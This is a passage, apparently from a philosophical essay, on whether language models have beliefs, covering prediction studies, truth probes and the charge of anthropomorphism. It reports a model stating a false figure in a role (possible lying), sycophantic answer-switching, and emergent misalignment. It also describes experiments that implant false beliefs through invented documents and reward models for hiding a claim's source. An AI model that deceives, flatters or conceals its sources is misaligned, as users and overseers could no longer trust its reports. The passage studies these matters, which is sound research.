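They estimated the rules from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three statements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. The score was how often the predictions ranked two cases with different outputs in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. For highly capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number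 barely improved the predictions, so there was no sign of a second general tendency.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated a common rule from two settings and two ways of wording a decision, then applied it to the third wording in the third setting. The predictions were still very accurate for the best models but became much worse for weaker ones. Asking a model for a probability also worked well. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the z inferred from all the other answers.

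Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent decisions. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to recommend the corresponding screening. But their responses to the different wordings still rose and fell together. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like a degree of belief and convert it into decisions inconsistently. Many people do the same when they say something is 60% likely and then turn down a generous bet on it. The difference in thresholds largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined closely.

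The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a capable model might write down a probability, compare it with the threshold and decide accordingly. The result would then mainly show that the model can follow instructions, although a careful doctor might do the same and the doctor's estimate would still be a belief. A greater limitation is that each prompt asks for a single decision. Claude Mythos 5 acted for many hours while writing that it was in a simulation, and a test of isolated decisions cannot show how well anyone could have predicted its behaviour over that run.

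Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful description of capable models in settings like these. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that those results are proper evidence of belief.

### Thermostats, chess computers and risk calculators

Suppose a hospital has a simple program that calculates the probability of kidney disease from a patient's details, compares it with a threshold that the doctor types in, and prints "screen" or "do not screen". A single number would predict every decision the program made. The program would do at least as well as GPT-5.6 Terra on the kidney cases, but nobody would say that it believes the patient is ill. A thermostat is simpler still, and we can predict when it will turn the heating on by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder.

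An interpretationist can accept that these devices have beliefs of a very limited kind. Dennett described his view as "the broadest liberalism". But if having beliefs requires so little, learning that language models have them is less interesting.

Another reply is that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing, because "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" predicts the same behaviour. The hospital's program has a formula that we can read, while no one can predict a large language model's decisions by working through its weights. Keeling and Street accordingly require mental states to belong to the *best* compact description of a system, which excludes the thermostat. If engineers later discovered a simpler way to predict a model, the interpretationist should say that it never had beliefs, rather than that it has lost them. This is consistent, but it means that today's predictive success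 can only be provisional evidence that a model has beliefs.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin distinguishes language models from simpler systems by the range of their belief-like states. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern one game, and it can't use them for anything else. A language model has belief-like states about almost every subject that people write about. It can combine them to reach new conclusions, and when it runs as an agent, they guide its actions. GPT-5.6 Terra also has a wider range than the hospital's program in the kidney example, because it can judge who is a werewolf as well. This is a good reason to group language models with people rather than with thermostats, although a sceptic may reply that even a very large collection of thermostats would have no beliefs.

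Jerry Fodor would have rejected the starting point of all these replies. He agreed that we predict one another remarkably well by ascribing beliefs, but thought this works because beliefs are real structures in the brain that cause what people do. On this view, a system without such structures could behave as if it had beliefs and have none, so it could be useful to describe it as a believer even though it isn't one, as Davidson argued with the missile.

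Ascribing beliefs can be useful even when the ascriptions are not literally true. We can often predict what a character in a play will do next from what the character believes and wants, although the character does not exist. Shevlin points out that these predictions succeed because a real author or actor, who has beliefs, works out what the character would do. If a chatbot is only playing a role and has no beliefs, something else must explain why predictions about it succeed.

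A sceptic might compare a chatbot to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result often makes sense although nobody planned it, and a model might combine familiar pieces of human behaviour in the same way. Shevlin thinks this fairly describes early models and base models, which change voice and purpose unpredictably. The comparison fits less well when a chatbot keeps to one purpose while it searches the web, takes in what it finds and works with other agents.

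Chalmers sets the disagreement aside with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret it as behaving like something that believes it is raining, whether or not it really does. A traditionalist can agree that capable language models have quasi-beliefs. The remaining question is what would make a quasi-belief a belief. Fodor's answer was a certain kind of inner structure, which we would have to look inside the model to find. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, advise against starting inside the model, because they think the current methods are too fragile and that claims about a model's beliefs should rest on what it does.

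### Whose belief it would be

We also have to say what has the belief. When a model playing a press officer gives a false poverty figure, the character may believe it, even though the model gives the correct figure in other conversations. Nobody has lied if the believer is the character, but perhaps somebody has if the believer is something that underlies the character.

Philosophers have proposed several candidates. The table gives the main ones, with an objection to each.

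| Candidate | What it is | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The network with its weights, shared by all conversations | It behaves too differently in different conversations for one set of beliefs to fit |
| Hardware | The chips that run the model | One conversation may use chips in several cities, and one chip may serve many conversations |
| Instance | The model as it runs in a single conversation | A clever prompt can abruptly change how it behaves |
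| Thread | All the instances that take over one conversation from each other | They may be different models that share only a transcript |
| Persona | A stable character, such as the helpful assistant | Many of the characters that a model plays are too fleeting to qualify |

Chalmers favours the thread because a chatbot service may switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Jonathan Birch (2025) replies that nothing lasting is there. Each step of a conversation is a separate computation, possibly in a different data centre, and Birch thinks a written record is too little to connect them into one mind. He calls the impression of a single partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

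Beckmann and Butlin think that Birch overlooks how much a model carries forward. As it processes each token, it stores information that it uses when predicting later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, 64,000 connections link this stored information to the prediction that follows 100 tokens of text. Some of what models carry forward resembles a plan. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line.

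If another model takes over after the words "His hunger", it can read the transcript but doesn't receive the stored information, and it may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then involves two minds in succession, so they prefer the instance to the thread. If the same model continues on another computer, it reconstructs almost exactly the same states from the transcript, which they think is compatible with a single instance. Their argument against the thread assumes that inner states matter, as representationalists think. An interpretationist may still prefer the thread if the two models behave similarly enough for one set of beliefs to predict what both do.

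Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that whether to ascribe a belief to a model or to one instance of it may depend on the belief. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An instance whose reasoning had led it to suspect Jamie of being a werewolf tended to go on suspecting Jamie, while another instance of the same model did not. But one instance's answers usually helped to predict another's. It may therefore be reasonable to ascribe the suspicion about Jamie to an instance, but to ascribe the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda to the model, since that belief hardly varies between ordinary conversations.

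Keeling and Street defend the view that the character is the believer, using a comparison with the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her wish to keep order at court. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen, which also explain what happens when Roberta stops to argue about the rules. The two players' minds are enough to explain the game, so we have no reason to add two more for the characters.

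Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta. Several models may contribute to one character, and outside conversations with a user, a model may produce text that we can't predict any better by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The character is then the only thing, apart from the user, that we can usefully interpret as having a mind. They present this as a case for taking the idea seriously, assuming interpretationism is true.

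The press officer is a problem for Keeling and Street. When researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answer usually matched the MASK test's result. This is rather like Roberta breaking off to discuss the rules. Something remained after the role ended and could report that the figure was false, so the press officer looks more like the Queen than like a believer. Keeling and Street could reply that the usual assistant was playing the press officer and that the assistant is itself a character. That seems plausible, and it fits Beckmann and Butlin's view of the assistant as an unusually stable persona. But it means that only some of a chatbot's characters have beliefs, and that we can't tell which ones from their words alone.

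### Belief by degrees

Shevlin proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states.

The proposal relies on Shevlin's view that belief is a shallow concept, whereas nausea, like mental imagery, is a deep one. We judge from how a friend eats, votes and argues over the years that she believes eating meat is wrong, and we would not take that back on learning something surprising about her neurons. Shevlin compares the English verbs "fly" and "swim". We say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, because "fly" covers many ways of moving through the air and "swim" only a few ways of moving through water.

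Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018) disagree that belief is shallow. They hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against them, and hold them more strongly over time. If these features are essential to belief, language models probably have no beliefs. Shevlin replies that whether they are essential depends on what we want to understand. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cells. Someone studying vertebrate vision has to mention the vertebrate kind, but someone studying vision in general does not. Similarly, a theory of human belief might include the discomfort people feel at contrary evidence, while a theory of belief in general might leave it out.

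Human beliefs also vary widely. Your belief about where you left your glasses lasts until you find them and involves little feeling, while a religious conviction may last a lifetime and be part of who you are. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often do not ask where the real relative went or who arranged the exchange. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such delusions are halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin concludes that we should compare states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much feeling they involve.

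A chatbot can combine what it learns from a user with almost anything else it has learned, but without stored memory it loses that information when the conversation ends. Claude Mythos 5's state when it wrote that it was in a simulation would rank low for responsiveness to evidence. A chess computer's assessment of a position responds well to changes on the board but combines with nothing outside the game. These comparisons do not establish where belief begins, and Shevlin does not offer a cut-off. A traditionalist could accept them all and still reserve the word "belief" for states that resemble ordinary human beliefs in every respect. But the Capgras patient's conviction would not qualify either, so the traditionalist would have to deny that the patient believes it or explain why a human's state can count as belief without meeting that standard when a machine's cannot.

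## Looking for beliefs inside the model

If Fodor was right that beliefs are inner structures, we have to look for them inside the believer. Nobody can yet do this with Ana's brain in any detail. With a language model, researchers can read every number in the network and change any of them while it runs. So they can ask whether something in the model represents Burundi as south of Rwanda and plays the same role as such a representation does in Ana.

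### What a probe finds

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. They give the model sentences they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the numbers it computes at the last token of each. The probe learns to tell from these numbers alone whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

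Most probes are simple. If h is the list of numbers and w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, it computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where w·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose h were (2, −1) and w were (1.5, 0.5). Then w·h would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probe would give the sentence a 92% chance of being true. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the weights still pick out a direction, and the further a sentence lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers call this a truth direction.

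A probe can work well without finding a belief. Any fact settled enough to use in a test is one that most people accept and many websites repeat, so the probe may have found a representation of what people commonly say. It may also be responding to wording. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

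Even if a probe tracked truth perfectly, it would show only that the model's activity carries information about truth, as tree rings carry information about rainfall. The model might not use that information.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation in an LLM belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense the label makes. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no LLM has a representation that qualifies.

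*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Simple geography meets this condition. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied four small models and could almost perfectly separate true from false sentences about which country a city is in. They did less well with sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on such sentences had a 0.82 chance of ranking a random true sentence above a random false one, where guessing would give 0.5. For sums with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, the chance in one set-up was only 0.59. The model may have no belief about such a sum until it has written out the working, just as most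 people have none when they first read it.

*Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation as false. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed this test, but probes on newer models do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes carried over to negated sentences on all six topics tested in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and on none in the older and smaller Llama-2-7B. Results also depend on which layer is probed. In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain sentences classified negated ones almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers it classified them correctly. The early layers seem to register mainly whether a sentence contains a "not", while whether it is true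 is represented only later.

According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), models' internal representations are less coherent when sentences look less like familiar text, because they then separate true from false less reliably. A belief about Paris should hold even when the sentence is oddly phrased. Coherence alone would not establish belief either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be perfectly consistent.

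*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked on the other four. But probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on flattery, where the model answered a science question, then switched to another answer because a user who claimed to have a PhD preferred it. They scored only about 0.55 at telling these answers from ones where the model had not given way. A probe trained on all the material did well everywhere, so a common direction exists, but training on one subject did not identify it.

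The success with fiction also gives a reason to doubt that the direction represents belief. The test counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, along with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". People who know both sentences believe the second, but believe only that the first is true in the story. A direction that treats the two alike may instead track which sentences are correct things to say. Shanahan likewise complained that the bare model's task does not distinguish Frodo's return from Armstrong's walk on the Moon.

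*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation. In a similar test by Ying and colleagues, pushing the model's activity along a direction specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a direction that affected a model's output but did not reliably separate true from false sentences elsewhere.

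Current evidence supports accuracy for simple facts, and coherence in the more capable models. Uniformity and use each have support too, but Ying and colleagues found that different directions satisfy them. This is evidence against a single inner label for truth that the model uses on every subject, but weaker evidence against the model having beliefs. Ana's belief about Burundi needs the right content and the right role, and few representationalists would insist that it share a label with her beliefs about arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition, included because a scattered representation would be hard to find and read.

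### Readings that flip during a conversation

People's beliefs also mostly last from one hour to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must last too. One reason this matters is that a model's internal representations can change a great deal within a single conversation, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), including Shanahan, report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

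Researchers trained a probe on general yes-or-no questions, then gave Google's Gemma 3 a pre-written conversation in which it praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe classified true answers about chakras as false and false ones as true. The model's own answers to these questions also went from 78% correct to none correct. On basic science, both the probe's readings and the model's answers changed little. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story had much less effect.

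Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and resist saying that its "beliefs" changed. A person can likewise argue both sides of a case without changing their mind. But if the probe's readings change with the role, the probe may never have been measuring beliefs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) adds that a probe can do worse than chance because it fails to distinguish the right answer from the answer the situation calls for, so a reversed reading does not show that the model no longer represents the truth.

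*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found more stability. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The prompts changed what the model said but hardly moved its truth direction. This need not contradict the Gemma result. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read the model's activity at the end of a statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's own "yes" or "no". The two studies also used different models, and nobody has yet established which difference matters.

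### Training false facts into a model

A model that says cakes bake at 350°F (about 175°C) may believe it or may just be repeating what recipes say. Researchers can learn more by training a model to accept something false and checking whether it reasons and acts as if it were true. One of the false claims Slocum, Minder and colleagues used in *Believe It or Not* (2025) was that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C).

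They used 24 false claims. Some were plausible news, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B: arguing for it in a prompt, editing the weights that link a subject to a fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

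The researchers then set tasks that depended on the implanted claim without mentioning it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, to discuss safety in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompts and documents both led models to work from the implanted claims, except for many of the absurd ones, while editing the weights mostly failed to do so.

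The researchers challenged false claims that they had given to models in prompts or in training documents. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only from a prompt often gave it up. Those trained on documents usually kept it and argued back, though less reliably when the claim was absurd. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Perhaps the nearest human case is Dennett's example of the child who only half believes that Daddy is a doctor.

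Slocum and colleagues also used an ordinary truth probe, which usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim came from documents or only from a prompt. Since the prompted models so often backed down, this result does not show that a model holds a claim firmly. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them, but none about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about recent events before then. Even when a probe caught a falsehood, the model may not have disbelieved it, because the invented documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise, which the probe may have detected instead.

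In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) later tried to train one model to accept any claim put in a marked place in its prompt. They trained models on documents about many false claims and tested them on new ones. One new claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one test question was about the capital's altitude. An answer counted only if the model relied on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The models still abandoned the claims under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

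Sutradhar and Roger also translated the activity of the middle layers into words and counted terms like "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but rarely when the trained model did. But they warn against relying on behaviour alone. In a further stage, they rewarded models for not mentioning the prompt, which might teach a model to hide the source of a claim without changing how strongly it believes the claim.

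Sturgeon and colleagues applied similar tests to models that had learned a character through training. They put the probe's readings on a scale where 0 is the average for false sentences and 1 the average for true ones:

| Further training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in the reading for false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
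| Deeper training in the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is an example of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The comparison is rough because this row uses different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. Still, deeper character training made the model about as stubborn as training on bad medical advice did, while moving the probe's reading less than half as far. Models can therefore behave similarly while their inner states differ, though behaviour and inner state are related. Among the lightly trained characters, the model defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones.

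These experiments treat resistance to argument as a sign of belief. That helps to distinguish belief from pretence, but beliefs should also change in response to good evidence, as Shanahan requires. The cake model resisted even though its opponent was right. A human baker who argued back for four rounds would certainly believe that 450°F was right, but we would know this from the rest of the baker's life, including how they bake.

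### How confident a model is

People believe some things more firmly than others, and researchers often report how confident an LLM is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about such reports.

They argue first that when researchers attribute a degree of confidence to a model, they generally mean it literally. Researchers offer experimental evidence for these attributions. They also say they want honest models, and worry that a model could state well-calibrated probabilities just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has a confidence of its own to report. Researchers could still be wrong that models have such confidence, even if they mean the attributions literally.

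Keeling and Street are more cautious about the states themselves. They find it plausible that LLMs have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Such states might explain how a model navigates a simulated environment using typed commands, but patterns in text might explain it too. Probes provide some support, but a probe would also succeed if the model had *desires* that happened to be stronger for true sentences than for false ones. And a state that marks a sentence as true need not come in degrees.

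Finally, they argue that present methods may fail to measure a model's confidence even if it has some. Suppose we want to know how sure a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. We could ask it for a percentage, but the program picks the reply at random from the model's probabilities, so a second attempt may give a different figure. We could instead ask a hundred times whether Fincher directed it and count the answers. But the count depends on the temperature T, a setting that the user chooses. If the network gives token i the score xᵢ, its probability is

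P(tokenᵢ) = e^(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/T).

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only options and "Yes" has a probability of 75% when the temperature T is 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises this to 90%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 63%, even though the network's weights stay the same. Keeling and Street accept that T = 1, the usual value in training, might be a principled choice, but they say nobody has explained why the frequencies at that temperature should match the model's confidence.

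A third method is to read the probability the model gives to "Yes". But "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so we would have to add up the probabilities of all such words, do the same for words that mean no, and compare the totals. If these totals were 40% and 10%, the model's confidence would be 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. But "probably" and "perhaps" might have another 30%. These words also express a view about Fincher, and there is no obvious way to combine them with the rest. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

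Later research makes this worry more specific. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work in which the internal direction behind a model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one that tracked whether its answer was correct. In other work it describes, stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence is therefore the better candidate for a degree of belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, while the other signal is the better candidate by accuracy. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that a capable model's stated probability predicts its decisions well. Overconfident people show a similar split between confidence and accuracy, and we take their beliefs to be whatever they act on.

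### What a traditionalist could concede

A traditionalist could accept that a representation inside a model meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still deny that the model believes anything. On this view, the model has inner states that track the truth and guide what it writes, but it lacks the human setting that would make them beliefs. The traditionalist would say that it did not grow up among people and things, has nothing to lose by being wrong, and is not held to what it said before. Herrmann and Levinstein do not try to rule this view out. They chose their conditions to capture how beliefs track truth and guide action, and partly because the conditions are useful to researchers.

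If the states would work the same way with or without the setting, the disagreement is only about a word, and the traditionalist is like someone who insists that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has only schmeliefs about the filing deadline. But the setting may affect how the states work. Suppose we put the cake model in charge of a real oven, with a camera and a thermometer. A human baker who had read that cakes bake at 450°F would burn one or two and turn the oven down, even if nobody said the book was wrong. If the model's state only tracks what people write about cakes, the model might keep burning cakes until someone typed a complaint. A traditionalist who expects this disagrees with the representationalist about what the model will do.

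If the model did turn the oven down, and gave the lower temperature the next time someone asked for a recipe, the traditionalist would have to name something else that the baker has and the model lacks. One answer is that we can blame the baker for the ruined cakes, and the baker can apologise and promise to take more care. These differences are real, but a toddler who has learned that the oven is hot can hardly be blamed or make such promises either, and few people would deny that the toddler believes it.

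## The charge of anthropomorphism as an argument

Anyone who compares a language model with a baker or a toddler is likely to hear that they are anthropomorphising it, often as if that settled the matter. When one colleague says that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a paper and another replies "You're anthropomorphising", the first will probably take the remark back or say it was only a manner of speaking. Whether the first colleague needs to back down depends on what the second meant.

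### Two senses of the word

In the neutral sense, to anthropomorphise something is to ascribe human traits to it, rightly or wrongly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), an overview of research on the subject, defines the word this way. "Dogs get bored" is anthropomorphic in this sense and may well be true. In the critical sense, anthropomorphism is the mistake of ascribing human traits to something that lacks them. A sailor who sincerely says that the sea is angry makes this mistake.

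If the second colleague meant the word neutrally, the charge is correct but does no damage. Humans believe things, and the speaker did ascribe a belief to ChatGPT. If the colleague meant it critically, the charge is true only if ChatGPT lacks the belief, so it cannot also be the proof that ChatGPT lacks it. The argument seems to work only if the word changes its meaning halfway through:

1. Anyone who ascribes a belief to an AI system is anthropomorphising it.
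2. Anthropomorphising something is a mistake.
3. So anyone who ascribes a belief to an AI system is making a mistake.

If "anthropomorphism" is used in the neutral sense, the first step of the argument is true but the second is unsupported. If it is used in the critical sense, the second step is true by definition, but the first assumes the conclusion.

The same argument has a long history in the study of animals. In the early twentieth century, behaviourists refused to explain what animals do by thoughts, desires or other inner states, because they considered such explanations anthropomorphic. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, replies that calling such explanations a mistake begs the question, because it assumes that only humans have these states, which is what researchers were supposed to be finding out. A traditionalist about AI who has a separate argument, such as Davidson's,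 can still call belief ascriptions anthropomorphic, but then the separate argument has to show that AI systems lack beliefs, and the charge adds nothing to it.

The charge can still be useful to someone who does not assume the conclusion. It may be a warning that people see minds in things so readily that their impressions are poor evidence. Or it may be a claim about the burden of proof, that we should explain a machine's behaviour without appealing to beliefs unless the evidence requires it.

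### How easily people see minds

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described a chase, a fight, fear and an escape. Freire and colleagues review several explanations of this tendency to see agents in moving shapes. Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, thinks people detect agents too readily because doing so used to be safer. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does little harm compared with failing to recognize a real predator, which can be fatal.

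Language prompts the impression of a mind even more strongly than movement does. The "ELIZA effect", named after the early chatbot, is people's habit of reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify. Freire and colleagues also propose the term "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is, for example, seeing a face in a cloud when no face produced the pattern. In linguistic pareidolia, coherent and responsive text gives the impression of a mind even when it is not enough evidence of one. They add that this does not make every such impression wrong.

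How much an impression is worth depends on how often we would have it anyway. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fluent talk gives people the impression of belief in 95% of cases where a system has beliefs, and in 90% of cases where it has none. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the impression = odds before it × (0.95 / 0.90),

and the ratio in brackets is about 1.06. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the system had beliefs should now think there is a 51% chance. If people had the impression in only 5% of cases without belief, the ratio would be 19, and the same person should go from 50% to 95%. When Cappelen and Dever say that we are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, they are in effect saying that the second percentage is low. That is probably true of pavements and neighbours. The debunker's point is that it may be very high for machines that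 developers have trained to talk like us.

The fact that millions of people share the impression adds little evidence. If fifty people's impressions were independent, we could raise the ratio to the fiftieth power and get about 15, which would be respectable evidence. But the same fluent text causes all fifty impressions, so the forty-nine after the first add almost nothing.

The calculation also shows the limits of the warning. Since the ratio is still slightly above 1, the impression is not evidence against belief, and someone who was 80% confident for other reasons should remain about 80% confident. Some evidence about language models also does not depend on anyone's impression. By fitting equations to a model's recorded answers, Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number could predict its decisions about patients and werewolves. A critic can dispute whether the number is a degree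 of belief, but would need an argument other than people's tendency to see human traits where there are none.

### What people say about chatbots and what they believe

Surveys of whether people think chatbots have minds have mostly asked about consciousness. Shevlin describes two in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. In 2024 Colombatto and Fleming explained to participants what consciousness is and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero. In a larger survey by Global Dialogues, with more than 3,000 participants in seventy countries, about a third said that they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Adaptive behaviour, such as slowly changing its tone or asking an unprompted question, seemed to persuade them more than a chatbot's expressions of sympathy. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical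 than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

The two-thirds figure is less striking than it sounds, since it includes anyone who thought there was a 1% chance. Specialists were more doubtful when asked similar questions. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but a 70% chance that they would exist by 2100.

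None of these figures measures how many people think chatbots have *beliefs*. Someone could be certain that ChatGPT feels nothing and still think it believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Most interpretationists would see no conflict there, though Searle would. The surveys may therefore underestimate how many people ascribe beliefs to chatbots. They could also overestimate it, if some participants were thinking of a feeling of companionship and had no view about what the chatbot took to be true.

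Everyday talk is no better a measure, because people can say that a machine thinks something without believing it. Heider and Simmel's viewers described the shapes in emotional terms, but they very probably did not think a triangle could be afraid. At a pantomime, adults shout "He's behind you!" to a character who has not noticed the ghost, though none of them thinks the actor needs to be told. Grammar also encourages such talk. Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives ChatGPT the role of an agent. English has few short alternatives, so even a convinced sceptic about AI belief may warn you that ChatGPT wrongly thinks you wrote a paper.

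Shevlin calls an ascription "ironic" if the speaker does not mean it literally, and "unironic" if they would stand by it on reflection. We speak ironically about the characters in a novel and unironically about a dog that is anxious during a thunderstorm. Many people who talk about chatbots probably could not say which they are doing. Shevlin also thinks it is hard to stay ironic with a companion chatbot, because its designers have given it first-person pronouns and emotional language. Talk about *beliefs* may be hard to keep ironic because people may rely on what the chatbot is said to believe, whereas a pantomime audience does not rely on the character for anything. A colleague who tells you that ChatGPT thinks you wrote the paper may expect it to tell other people the same thing, and may advise you to do something about it.

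If much of this talk is ironic, the charge of anthropomorphism is often misplaced, because a speaker who never thought the machine had a belief has made no mistake about it. But the irony also weakens the ascriptionist's case, since ordinary talk can hardly support the view that chatbots have beliefs if the speakers don't hold that view themselves.

### Explaining the behaviour some other way

A more ambitious debunker tries to explain both the machine's behaviour and our reaction to it without mentioning beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street, 2025) assesses such arguments. In the paper's terms, a deflationist rejects every ascription of mental states to LLMs, while an inflationist accepts at least some.

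Many deflationists point to how a model was trained or how it produces its output, and conclude that we don't need to attribute beliefs to it. Grzankowski and colleagues say this argument works only if the alternative explanation is incompatible with the one that cites beliefs, and is also better. They doubt that next-token prediction meets the first condition. Their reason is much the same as one Shevlin gives elsewhere, that a description of someone's brain cells is compatible with a description of their beliefs.

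On the second condition, deflationists usually say that their explanation is simpler because it doesn't appeal to mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. Suppose a model passes the false-belief test about the girl and the marble. "It was predicting the next token" explains the correct answer, but it would have explained a wrong answer just as well. "It can work out what other people believe" is riskier, since it implies that the model will also succeed with quite different stories about mistaken people, which researchers can test.

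A deflationist can also make the riskier claim that the model is matching superficial patterns and will fail when the details change. That would be a real competing explanation, but it does not follow from the fact that developers trained the model to predict text. Only further tests can show whether the model relies on such patterns.

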